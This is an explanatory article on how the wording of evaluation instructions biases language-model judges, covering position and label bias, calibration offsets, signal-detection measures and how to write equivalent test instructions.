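# How the wording of evaluation instructions biases language-model judges

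## What a judge is asked, and how wording can enter the verdict

A language-model judge is a language model that reads one or more texts and returns a verdict, such as which of two is better or how many points one deserves. Researchers turned to such judges because human ratings of open-ended writing are slow and expensive to collect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human raters matched one another.

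A verdict depends on both the texts and the wording of the instruction that tells the judge what to decide. Two instructions that most readers would take to mean the same thing can produce different verdicts on the same texts.

### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge receives everything as one piece of text, the prompt. The invented example below uses the layout for comparing summaries from *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024).

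| Part | What the judge reads | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge until spring. | Background |
| Summary A | The Mill Street bridge will be shut until spring after a council vote. | First text to judge |
| Summary B | Council voting Tuesday, bridge of Mill Street is closing until the spring. | Second text to judge |
| Question | Which summary is more fluent? Answer A if summary A is better or B if summary B is better. | Evaluation instruction, ending with the allowed answers |
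| Answer | (blank) | Place for the verdict |

This is a pairwise judgment. The evaluation instruction stays the same for hundreds of pairs while the texts change. For each pair the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the verdict is whichever allowed answer has the higher probability:

$$y = \arg\max_{y' \in \{A,B\}} p(y' \mid x, I)$$

Here $x$ stands for the source and the two summaries, and $I$ for the instruction. The model conditions on both and has no separate channel for the material to be judged, so anything in $I$ that makes the letter A a likelier continuation raises the probability of the verdict "A", whatever the summaries are like. Wording that shifts ten points from A to B would reverse the verdict if the judge would otherwise put A at 55%, but not if it would put A at 85%. Wording is therefore most likely to change the verdict when the two texts are close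 in quality, and those are often the pairs people want a judge for.

Real prompts are usually longer. The default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, calls for a short explanation before the verdict, and allows a tie as a third answer. Other judges score a single text, so their allowed answers are numbers.

### What the verdicts are for

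The best-known use of language-model judges is comparing models. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older model to produce a win rate. If the newer model's answers always appeared as B, a judge with a lean towards A would lower that model's win rate even though its answers had not changed.

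Developers also train models on judges' verdicts. A judge picks the better of two answers many thousands of times, and its choices become preference labels, so a bias in the judge carries over into the training data. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits to a judge's rubric (its written grading criteria) could keep the criteria intact, pass the standard checks and still shift the judge's preferences in a consistent direction. In the worst case, accuracy in the domain of interest fell by 27.9% while benchmark performance held steady.

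A wrong verdict may do the most harm in safety scoring. A typical task is to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its safeguards, gives real help towards a forbidden goal. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges this question in two forms, whether the reply provided such help and whether it avoided providing it. A consistent judge that answers yes to one must answer no to the other. In one case, about a phishing email, the judge answered yes to both. Every judge contradicted itself some of the time. GPT-5-mini did so least often, in an average of 5.69% of cases across four tasks. GPT-5 did so on 10.67% of the jailbreak items. These results show that the wording of the question can decide whether a reply counts as dangerous. However, the rewordings are negations, which are harder to handle than plain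 paraphrases, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of phrasing would change a verdict.

Judges are now also used in deployed systems. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) lists moderating content, deciding whether a draft needs another revision, and settling disputes between agents in a longer workflow.

### Preference bias, position bias, prompt sensitivity and chance

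If a coin toss decides which summary in each of 100 pairs is labelled A, the better summary will be A in roughly 50 of them. A judge that picks A in 80 pairs has a preference bias, a tendency to favour one answer label regardless of the quality of the texts. The judge's decision rate is the share of pairs on which it picks A under a given instruction, in this case 80%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) uses "preference bias" more broadly, for almost any favouritism unrelated to quality, including a preference for long answers. The narrower sense is more useful for studying instructions.

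A judge's lean towards A may partly be position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of its place, since the text labelled A is nearly always shown first. Zheng and colleagues give an example with two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first, and each time its explanation described the winner as more detailed. The researchers then renamed the assistants in the prompt to separate the effect of position from that of the label. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases with the default names, but in only 11.2% after the renaming. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a bias towards the name "Assistant A", even though the default prompt already included instructions to avoid position biases and not to favour certain names.

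Those were 2023 models, judging answers that people could hardly tell apart either. Position bias has shrunk since then, but Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) conclude in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that stronger judges reduce it without removing it. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges and found that the bias depends strongly on how much the answers differ in quality.

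Prompt sensitivity is broader than either bias because it covers any change in verdicts caused by rewording, whether or not the changes favour one side. If the 100 pairs and their order stay the same but the question changes from "Which summary is more fluent?" to "Which summary reads more smoothly?", a judge might pick A for 50 pairs both times, yet switch from A to B on ten pairs and from B to A on another ten. The decision rate is unchanged and neither wording favours a letter, but a fifth of the verdicts depend on the wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a test that only scores verdicts against reference labels can miss compensating flips, because the gains and losses cancel. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) similarly separates general instability under rewording from errors that a particular wording pushes in one direction.

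Chance also affects verdicts. Many judges draw their answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a judge that receives the same pair in the identical prompt ten times may choose A seven times and B three times. Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. The order of the answers also changed at random between trials, so that figure includes both chance and position bias.

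High repeat agreement doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because a judge can make the same mistake consistently. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the best test-retest score, 0.992, but was also among the most position-biased judges.

### What "spurious correlation" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things vary together although neither affects the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Machine learning uses the term for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on it. A common example, which *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) recounts as a legend, is an army's tank detector that learned to recognise the sky because the photographs with tanks were taken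 in different weather from those without.

This requires three things: a feature, a dataset in which the feature goes along with a label, and a model that has learned the link. Writers often use the phrase without checking for all three. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that the notion frequently appears without a formal definition.

Within one evaluation, the judge's instruction is identical for every pair, so it cannot correlate with anything there. Any correlation in the strict sense must therefore be in the model's training data. As a made-up example, suppose that questions in that data ending in "choose the superior option" had A as their answer more often than B. A judge trained on it might then lean towards A whenever an instruction used the phrase. Checking a real case would mean searching the training data, which people who run judges can seldom do.

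"Spurious cue" is a weaker term that is easier to work with. It means a feature of the prompt that changes the verdict but has no bearing on the quality being judged. Anyone with access to the judge can test for one by changing the feature and comparing the verdict counts. The test doesn't explain how the model came to respond to the cue.

### The hypothesis of 2024

Zhou and colleagues hypothesised that prompt sensitivity in judges is "mainly due to the preference bias incurred by spurious correlations from the instructions". On this account, rewording changes verdicts mostly by making the judge lean towards a label, and that lean comes from spurious correlations attached to the wording.

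Their evidence bears on the first claim. When they paraphrased one instruction many times, the judge agreed best with human raters under the versions that led it to pick A about half the time. That fits the idea that instructions favoring one option reduce agreement with human raters, but it does not measure how much of the judge's sensitivity to wording is due to this bias, as "mainly" would require. They did not test the second claim. They identified no word or phrase as the cause and did not look for a link between any phrase and any label in training data.

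Their own prompts differ in too many ways to show what caused the effect. Under one instruction about fluency, the fairness score implies that the judge chose one of the two letters on about 92% of pairs. Under a reworded version, which a search procedure had picked for its balance, the figure was about 52%, a large change for a paraphrase. But the new version mentions "smoothness" as well as fluency, drops the request to "compare", and replaces two conditional sentences about returning a letter with a single one about choosing. Any of these edits could have caused the change, alone or in combination. The model may also have treated "smoothness" as a slightly different quality, in which case some of the changed verdicts would be answers to a different question and not evidence of bias. The hypothesis is therefore a plausible explanation of a real effect, but the work that proposed it did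 not test its causal claim.

### Cues in the instruction and cues in the texts

Most research on biased judges studies features of the texts being judged rather than the wording of the instructions. The classic example is length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and padded each by repeating the list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Judges also reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). Zhou, Huang and colleagues call such surface qualities "spurious features", a term easily confused with the 2024 hypothesis. They concede that human readers like detail and fluency too, so a judge that ignored these qualities completely would be worse.

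That defence does not apply to an instruction that tilts the verdict towards a letter, because the instruction contains no information about which text should win. When the texts swap places, padding still helps the text that contains it, but an instruction that favours the letter A helps whichever text is now labelled A.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds this division into its catalogue of twelve biases. It treats a fake citation inserted into an answer as a change to the answer, and a statement that 90% of people prefer the first answer as an influence through the instruction. That statement openly recommends a winner, whereas the hypothesis of 2024 is about instructions that recommend nothing and differ only in phrasing. Those instructions are the subject from here on.

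Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, came close to isolating such cues for judges that give scores by holding the judged text constant and altering only the rest of the prompt. Writing the five score levels as Roman numerals instead of 1 to 5 changed GPT-4o's score for 16.5% of the responses in one set of 2,780, with the judge's randomness setting at zero. They had started investigating after they added one example of a four-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial advice assistant and the scores of other, unrelated answers changed.

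The boundary between text cues and instructions is not always clear. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attaches labels such as "Expert" or "Human" to the candidate answers. These labels are part of neither the answers nor the instruction, but they act like text cues because each is attached to one answer. An instruction can also change how strongly a text cue affects the verdict. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists "level of detail" among the qualities to reward and, a few lines later, tells the judge not to be influenced by length. If a rewording dropped the first phrase and kept the second, longer answers might well win less often, but the judge's decision rate would not reveal the change as long as the longer answer was A in half the pairs.

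## Why a judge shares the biases of prompted classifiers

Researchers used language models as classifiers before they used them as judges. A prompted classifier is a language model that sorts texts into categories using only a prompt, without further training. To classify a film review, for instance, the prompt might give the review followed by the word "Sentiment:", and the prediction is "Positive" or "Negative", whichever the model makes more probable as the next word. A pairwise judge chooses between A and B by the same rule, so it is a classifier whose input is two summaries and whose categories are two letters. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses $C$ for the context, which is everything in the prompt except the text to classify.

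A judge and a prompted classifier follow the same procedure, so anything in $C$ that makes a classifier favour a label could do the same to a judge. By 2023 researchers had described several such biases in classifiers. Most of that work used prompts containing solved examples, which many judge prompts lack, so each bias can help explain how judges behave only if the instruction itself can cause a similar one.

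### Majority label, recency and common token bias

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 with prompts that began with a few solved examples, such as reviews labelled with the correct sentiment. With four examples about film reviews, the smallest version they tested scored between 54.3%, which is close to guessing, and 93.4%, depending only on the order of the examples. They traced this instability to three biases.

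The first, majority label bias, is a tendency to repeat the label that occurs most often among the examples. When a prompt had more Positive examples than Negative ones, the model predicted Positive far too often on a test set with equal numbers of each. In a test of factual recall, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although one of those four was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. On a task with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and the model often just repeated that example's label.

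An instruction without examples still mentions the labels, sometimes unevenly. "Answer A if summary A is better or B if summary B is better" contains each letter twice. "Is summary A better? Answer A if summary A wins, otherwise answer B" contains A three times and B once. An instruction that shows the required format with a verdict filled in, such as "Example output: A", is even closer to the one-example prompts that lowered GPT-3's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues counted labels attached to examples, not mentions in a sentence, so their results don't establish that uneven mentions would have the same effect.

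Recency bias is a tendency to repeat the label of the last example. After three Positive examples followed by a Negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews Negative. In the recall test, the model gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points too often.

In a judge's instruction, the counterpart is the last label before the verdict. Many instructions end with "or B if summary B is better", so a simple recency bias would favour B. Judges often lean the other way. Zheng and colleagues found that most of their judges favoured the answer shown first. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer, labelled A, on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. Such a lean could follow the letter or the position, but either way it is not a recency bias. The 2021 result is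 therefore a good reason to expect order to matter, but it doesn't reliably predict which answer benefits.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to produce words that were common in its pretraining data, the text from which it first learned language. GPT-3 classified encyclopedia entries as "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set had equal numbers of each. Across all 14 topics, how often the model predicted a label correlated moderately (0.67) with how often the label's name appeared on the web.

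For a judge, common token bias would depend on the choice of labels. A and B are not equally common, since "a" is also an English word, and "first" and "second" or 1 and 2 would have different frequencies. A paraphrase that keeps the letters A and B also keeps any difference in frequency between them. Common token bias could therefore give a judge a constant preference for one label, but it could not by itself explain why that preference changes when someone rewords the question.

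### Contextual bias and domain-label bias

Zhou and colleagues (2023) use "contextual bias" for any unfair tendency towards a label that comes from the context $C$, including majority label bias, recency bias and the effects of the template. When a prompt has no examples, the context is just the instruction, so a judge's contextual bias is whatever the instruction adds to the score of A or B regardless of the texts.

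The term describes an effect without specifying which words produce it, or even which label they favour. On the same film-review dataset, one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts biased GPT-3 towards Positive, while the PaLM 2-S model in *Batch Calibration* was biased towards negative.

One way to expose a contextual bias is to remove the content and see which label the model still favours. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the review in one prompt with "N/A", GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, rather than the neutral 50%. This method works less well when a task involves two texts. In the 2023 study, a model asked whether a sentence answered a question leaned towards "yes" when both were replaced with "N/A", probably because the two strings matched. A pairwise judge also compares two texts, so its response to two blanks may reflect the relation between them as well as the instruction.

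Sometimes the subject matter itself favours a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the task of labelling tweets "hate" or "neutral". When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model had no preference. When they drew the random words from the tweets in the dataset, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The scrambled words formed no statement that could be hateful, so the vocabulary alone must have produced the lean. They call this domain-label bias and measure it by comparing the label probabilities under the two kinds of random text:

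$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \left| P(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{in-domain}}) \right|$$

The sum runs over the labels $\mathcal{Y}$. If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the hate-speech task scores 0.45 on this measure, where 0 means no bias of this kind.

Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest in tasks that involve detecting something, such as hate speech or irony. On the most affected datasets, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better on such tasks. On three tweet datasets, adding a written task instruction raised GPT-3's average score only from 47.4 to 47.7 out of 100. A version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions improved more, from 58.5 to 64.1, but correcting for label bias raised its score further.

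When Fei and colleagues then renamed the labels X and Y, the bias largely disappeared, because the words in hateful tweets have no association with the letter X. A pairwise judge that answers A or B should be similarly protected, since words about a bridge closure have no obvious link to either letter. A judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" lacks this protection. Chemistry terms in a harmless conversation might bias it towards "unsafe", and so might words in the instruction such as "attack" or "violation". The claim about instruction words is an extrapolation, because Fei and colleagues varied words in the texts, not in the instruction. After correction for the bias, however, GPT-J performed best with the original label names, apparently because "hate" and "neutral" helped it recognise the task.

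### A constant offset, worked through

Zhao and colleagues observed that the three biases they identified usually combined to simply shift the model's probabilities towards one label. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a high probability for far too many reviews. It still ranked the reviews well, so when the researchers required a probability of 68% for a Positive verdict instead of 50%, accuracy reached 94%.

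The same idea gives a simple model of a judge:

$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = q + b_I$$

The left side is the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when A and B are equally likely and positive when A is ahead. The quality term $q$ shows how much better the judge considers text A than text B, and it differs from pair to pair. The offset $b_I$ depends only on the instruction $I$ and is the same for every pair. Converting back to a probability gives

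$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + b_I)}}$$

Suppose one wording of an instruction has an offset of 0.8 and another has none. An offset of 0.8 is plausible for an older model, since GPT-3's corrected threshold of 68% corresponds to about 0.75 on this scale.

| Quality term | Probability of A, no offset | Probability of A, offset 0.8 | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (A clearly better) | 88% | 94% | Stays A |
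| 0.5 (A slightly better) | 62% | 79% | Stays A |
| 0 (even) | 50% | 69% | Tie becomes A |
| −0.5 (B slightly better) | 38% | 57% | B becomes A |
| −2 (B clearly better) | 12% | 23% | Stays B |

An even pair goes to A with a probability of 69%. The pair at −0.5 flips from B to A because −0.5 + 0.8 is above zero, but the pair at −2 stays with B because −2 + 0.8 is still below zero. In general, the offset reverses a verdict only if B is better by less than 0.8, so all the reversals are on close pairs. When A is already better, the offset only makes the judge more confident in a correct answer.

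The offset's overall effect depends on how many pairs are close. Suppose the quality terms are normally distributed around zero. With a standard deviation of 1, most pairs are fairly close, and an offset of 0.8 reverses about 29% of the verdicts and raises the decision rate from 50% to 79%. With a standard deviation of 3, the same offset reverses about 11% and raises the decision rate to only 61%. An instruction with a fixed offset can therefore look nearly fair on easy pairs and badly biased on hard ones.

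Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model draws its answer, changes how much an offset matters. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge with two equally common instructions whose log-odds are equal and opposite. The log-odds are divided by the temperature, so lowering it moves the probabilities further from 50%. With offsets of 0.8 and −0.8 and an even pair, the judge picks A with a probability of 69% under the first instruction and 31% under the second at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 the probabilities are 98% and 2%, and at zero the judge always picks A under the first instruction and B under the second.

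People often set the temperature to zero to make a judge consistent. In this example, doing so makes repeated verdicts identical, but the wording then decides every one of them. Feng and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect when they tested Qwen3.6-27B on 40 items under 48 wordings. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0, the probability that two identical requests would get different verdicts dropped from about 0.35 to 0.006, while the part of the disagreement they attributed to wording rose from about 0.011 to 0.054. Gemma4-31B showed a smaller increase.

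### Where the analogy fails

The offset model assumes that an instruction adds the same amount to every pair. In practice wording can do at least two other things, and a fuller model needs terms for both:

$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = w_I\, q_I + b_I$$

The weight $w_I$ measures how strongly quality counts under instruction $I$. A request to check each summary sentence by sentence might raise it, and a vague request for a preference might lower it. If the weight doubles while the offset stays at 0.8, the verdict on the pair at −0.5 returns to B, because 2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 is below zero. Without an offset, changing the weight changes the judge's confidence but not its verdict, as long as the weight stays positive.

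The quality term also has a subscript now, because the instruction may change which qualities the judge scores. A summary with short, correct, abrupt sentences might win on "fluency" and lose on "smoothness". Replacing one word with the other would then help some texts and hurt others, and we could not describe that effect by adding a single number to every pair.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, offers a way to tell a lean from a loss of ability. In a judge's case, the hit rate $H$ is how often it picks A when A is better, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often it picks A when B is better. From these two rates come a measure of discriminability, $d'$, and a measure of the lean, called the criterion, $c$:

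$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A judge with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a $d'$ of about 2 and no lean. If a new instruction changes the rates to 93% and 31%, $d'$ stays at about 2 but $c$ falls to −0.5, so the judge tells the texts apart as well as before but now favours A. If the rates become 69% and 31% instead, the judge has no lean, but $d'$ is halved.

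Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models deciding whether to refuse a request. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a request. They tested eight kinds of prompt, such as ones telling the model to refuse harmful requests or to ask for clarification, each at three levels of clarity. Once differences between models and levels of clarity were set aside, the kind of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in the criterion but only 8.0% of that in discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Clearer prompts led to more refusals without reliably improving the models' ability to tell safe from unsafe requests.

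This favours the offset model as a first approximation, with some reservations. A prompt that stresses refusal is an instruction to refuse more, so part of the shift is obedience. A paraphrased judging instruction has the same meaning as the original, and its effects may be divided differently between the criterion and the ability to discriminate. The three newest models in the study also answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The two measures can also change together. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature acts as a criterion shift when models answer factual questions, and found that it also changed their ability to discriminate.

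Swapping the order of the two texts provides a more direct test, on judges themselves. The swap changes the sign of the quality term but not the offset, so text 1 has log-odds of $q + b$ in its favour when it is labelled A and $q - b$ when it is labelled B. Order averaging takes the mean of the two probabilities, which is above 50% exactly when $q$ is positive, whatever the offset. If instructions differed only in their offsets, they would therefore all produce the same verdicts after order averaging. This would also be true if they differed in weight, because a positive weight never changes the sign of $q$.

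In a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues applied order averaging to Llama-3 8B's judgments of summary coherence. The averaged decision rates moved much closer to 50%, as the offset model predicts, but agreement with human raters still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on how the instruction was phrased. A constant offset or a uniform weight cannot explain this remaining spread, so either the paraphrases changed the criteria the judge applied, or their bias towards one answer letter differed from pair to pair. The result covers only one model and one quality, but it rules out the idea that wording only adds a constant.

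Many judges write an explanation before the verdict. The equation describes only the step at which the model produces a letter, and by then the explanation has usually decided the verdict, so a bias would have to act on the explanation. Explaining first doesn't make a judge safer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges with and without written reasoning on pairs shown in both orders. Removing the reasoning always lowered the squared error between the two judgments, a measure dominated by the worst cases, even where it raised the average error. Judges that reasoned first therefore had more cases of extreme position bias.

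According to *JudgeSense*, some researchers argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of reading answers from label probabilities or matching them too rigidly, and that results vary less when a language-model judge grades the answers instead. If they are right, the older experiments on classifiers overstate how unstable language models are in general. However, a judge that chooses between two letters is exposed to the same problem, so using a judge doesn't necessarily avoid it.

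### Where the offset could come from

An offset could come from word associations that the model learned in pretraining. It could also come from instruction tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on instructions paired with good responses, if the model learned to link a phrasing with a label during that stage. In some cases the offset may not be a bias, because the new wording changes the task slightly and the judge responds correctly to the change.

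Swapping the positions of the two texts helps to identify a real change of criterion, because a text that the new wording favours should keep winning when it moves from A to B. The results after averaging over both orders suggest that some of the effect depends on the texts and not only on their positions. The change may still be illegitimate, because the judge might have adopted a criterion that no human reader would find in the new wording. Human raters would have to answer both versions of the question to settle that.

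There is good evidence that classifiers associate certain words with certain labels. When Fei and colleagues changed only the source of the random words, and then only the label names, the bias appeared and disappeared as expected if these associations caused it. They attribute the associations to pretraining, which fits their experiments, but they didn't trace any association back to the training text.

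In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning on a model's cognitive biases. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets three times, then measured 32 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same base should have similar biases if the biases come from pretraining, whereas biases from the instruction data should be similar across models tuned on the same dataset.

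Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data. On a score from −1 to 1 for how well each model fits its group, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers tuned showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

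Tuning may play a larger role than that conclusion suggests. A score of 0.104 indicates weak grouping, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data. Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, both base models had belief bias scores close to zero, but after their original tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. The base model seems to have determined the direction of the bias, but the bias became visible only after tuning. The experiment makes pretraining a more plausible origin for a judge's offset but does not test it, because none of the 32 biases was a preference for an answer letter.

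In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same answers with and without irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In three open models, they recorded the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads. Each kind of cue shifted these states in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to the states for an answer without the cue moved the score as if the cue had been there, and subtracting it from the states for an answer with the cue returned the score almost to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

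They also swapped the shifts between cues. The correct shift had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of a shift taken from a different cue, which in turn had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random shift. The shifts would have been interchangeable if every bias changed the score through the same mechanism, and the wrong shift would have done no better than a random one if the biases were unrelated. The biases seem to be partly related, which suggests that a single offset may be the sum of several partly separate influences.

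Xu and colleagues claim that these shifts are enough to produce biased scores, but they don't claim that a cue acts only through them. Their method shows how a trained model responds to a cue, not where in training it learned that response. They also attached the cues to the answers and kept the instruction neutral. Applying the same method to two paraphrases of one instruction would show whether wording shifts a judge's hidden states in a similar way.

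## Writing test instructions that ask for the same judgment

A change in verdict between two instructions counts as bias only if both ask for the same judgment. Elkins and Chun (2026) explain in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* that diverging answers are not evidence of failure if readers could legitimately interpret two paraphrases differently.

A careful human reader is the best reference for deciding whether two instructions ask for the same judgment. If that reader would also change their verdict when given the new instruction, the wording has changed the criterion and the judge is right to change its verdict. Otherwise, the change in the judge's verdict is a spurious effect of the wording.

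Published tests don't always separate changes in wording from changes in the task. Yagubyan tested two judges with a pair of templates described as semantically equivalent, using ten questions and 20 trials per question. The answer that won most trials differed between the templates on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. But one template also contained step-by-step instructions, which may have led the judges to examine the answers differently. The differences could come from the phrasing, from the added instructions or, with so few questions, partly from chance.

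### A checklist

Six features of an instruction need to stay the same before a comparison can say anything about wording.

| Feature | What to check | A change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer set | Both versions allow the same answers, written the same way | "A or B" becomes "1 or 2" |
| Polarity | Each answer means the same thing in both versions | "Is the reply safe?" becomes "Is the reply unsafe?" |
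| Criterion | Both versions name the same quality | "More fluent" becomes "better written" |
| Threshold | The same degree of difference or harm is enough | "Any error" becomes "a serious error" |
| Exceptions | The same cases are exempt | "Ignore misspelled names" becomes "ignore misspellings" |
| Default | Doubtful cases get the same answer | "If unsure, answer UNSAFE" disappears |

Here is an invented instruction with one rewording that passes and one that fails.

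| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Original | Which summary is more fluent? Ignore misspelled names. Answer A or B, or C if they are equally fluent. |
| Good rewording | Decide which of the two summaries is the more fluent. Disregard names with spelling mistakes. Reply with A or B, or with C if both are equally fluent. |
| Bad rewording | Pick the summary that reads better. Disregard misspellings. Reply with A or B, or with C if neither is clearly ahead. |

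The bad rewording asks for a different judgment, which is easy to miss because the answer set and the polarity are unchanged. "Reads better" could cover organisation as well as fluency, and the exception now extends to every misspelling. The word "clearly" raises the threshold for naming a winner, so doubtful pairs are labelled C. If summary A is slightly more fluent, the correct answer is A under the original and C under the bad rewording. Counting that change as bias would penalise the judge for following its instructions.

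The set of answers a judge can choose from affects its scores even when one set converts exactly into another. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) numbered the levels of a rubric in reverse and converted the scores back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the originals better than scores from a repeat of the original prompt did, and in 25 the loss of agreement was statistically clear. Changing the labels and the phrasing together would therefore mix their effects.

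Reversed polarity causes a similar problem. The Llama judges in the study by Hwang and colleagues tended to answer "yes" slightly too often, and the OpenAI judges slightly too rarely. A judge that leans towards "yes" will call more replies dangerous when asked whether they give harmful help than when asked whether they avoid giving it. *JudgeSense* withdrew an early version of its benchmark, whose faults included a template with reversed polarity that inflated disagreement for every judge.

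Some statements that look like opposites aren't exact opposites. Elkins and Chun asked 16 models about moral dilemmas, using proposals of the form "They should" and "They should not". Someone who considers an action permissible but optional can reject both. After the researchers converted the answers to a common scale, four small models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time under the first form and 77% under the second. Part of that gap could be legitimate if the models considered the action optional, but human coders found an explicit judgment of "permissible" in only one of 198 responses.

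Deliberately changing the threshold can be useful in an experiment, but it tests something other than the effect of wording. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes a "strict" rubric that treats any material factual error as a reason to reject a response. A judge that gives different verdicts under that rubric and the standard one may have applied both correctly.

A judge that ignored its instructions would also give stable verdicts under equivalent wordings, so stability alone isn't enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, directly tested whether a judge's verdicts change when the instructions do. It took 1,000 health conversations with model-written responses and used a language model to reverse the criterion in each rubric. The judge reversed its verdict, as it should have, in only 16.8% of cases with responses by Gemma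 and 32.2% with responses by Llama. A good test therefore includes both equivalent instructions and instructions whose meaning changes.

### The policy-invariance study

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both kinds of comparison. Their judges read a safety policy and a trajectory (the record of what an AI agent received and did) and answered SAFE or UNSAFE. The policy listed six grounds for UNSAFE, including assisting with illegal activity, sharing user data without authorisation and taking a consequential action the user had not verified. The researchers kept the trajectories fixed and changed only the policy.

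Three kinds of rewrite were meant to preserve a clause's meaning. The following examples apply each kind to the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

| Rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." |
| Vocabulary | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." |
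| Exception placement | "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable." A further sentence makes all other sharing a violation. |

GPT-5.4-thinking, which did not serve as a judge, wrote the rewrites. Three annotators then compared each one with its original on six dimensions:

- deontic force, meaning the strength of words such as "must", "should" and "may"
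- the range of behaviour the policy covers
- the exceptions and what triggers them
- the burden of proof, or who has to justify an action
- the default verdict when it is uncertain whether a rule applies
- the level of risk that makes an action unsafe

The researchers certified a rewrite as equivalent only if all three annotators rated all six dimensions as preserved. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites passed. The researchers regenerated the rest and sent them back to the annotators until they passed too.

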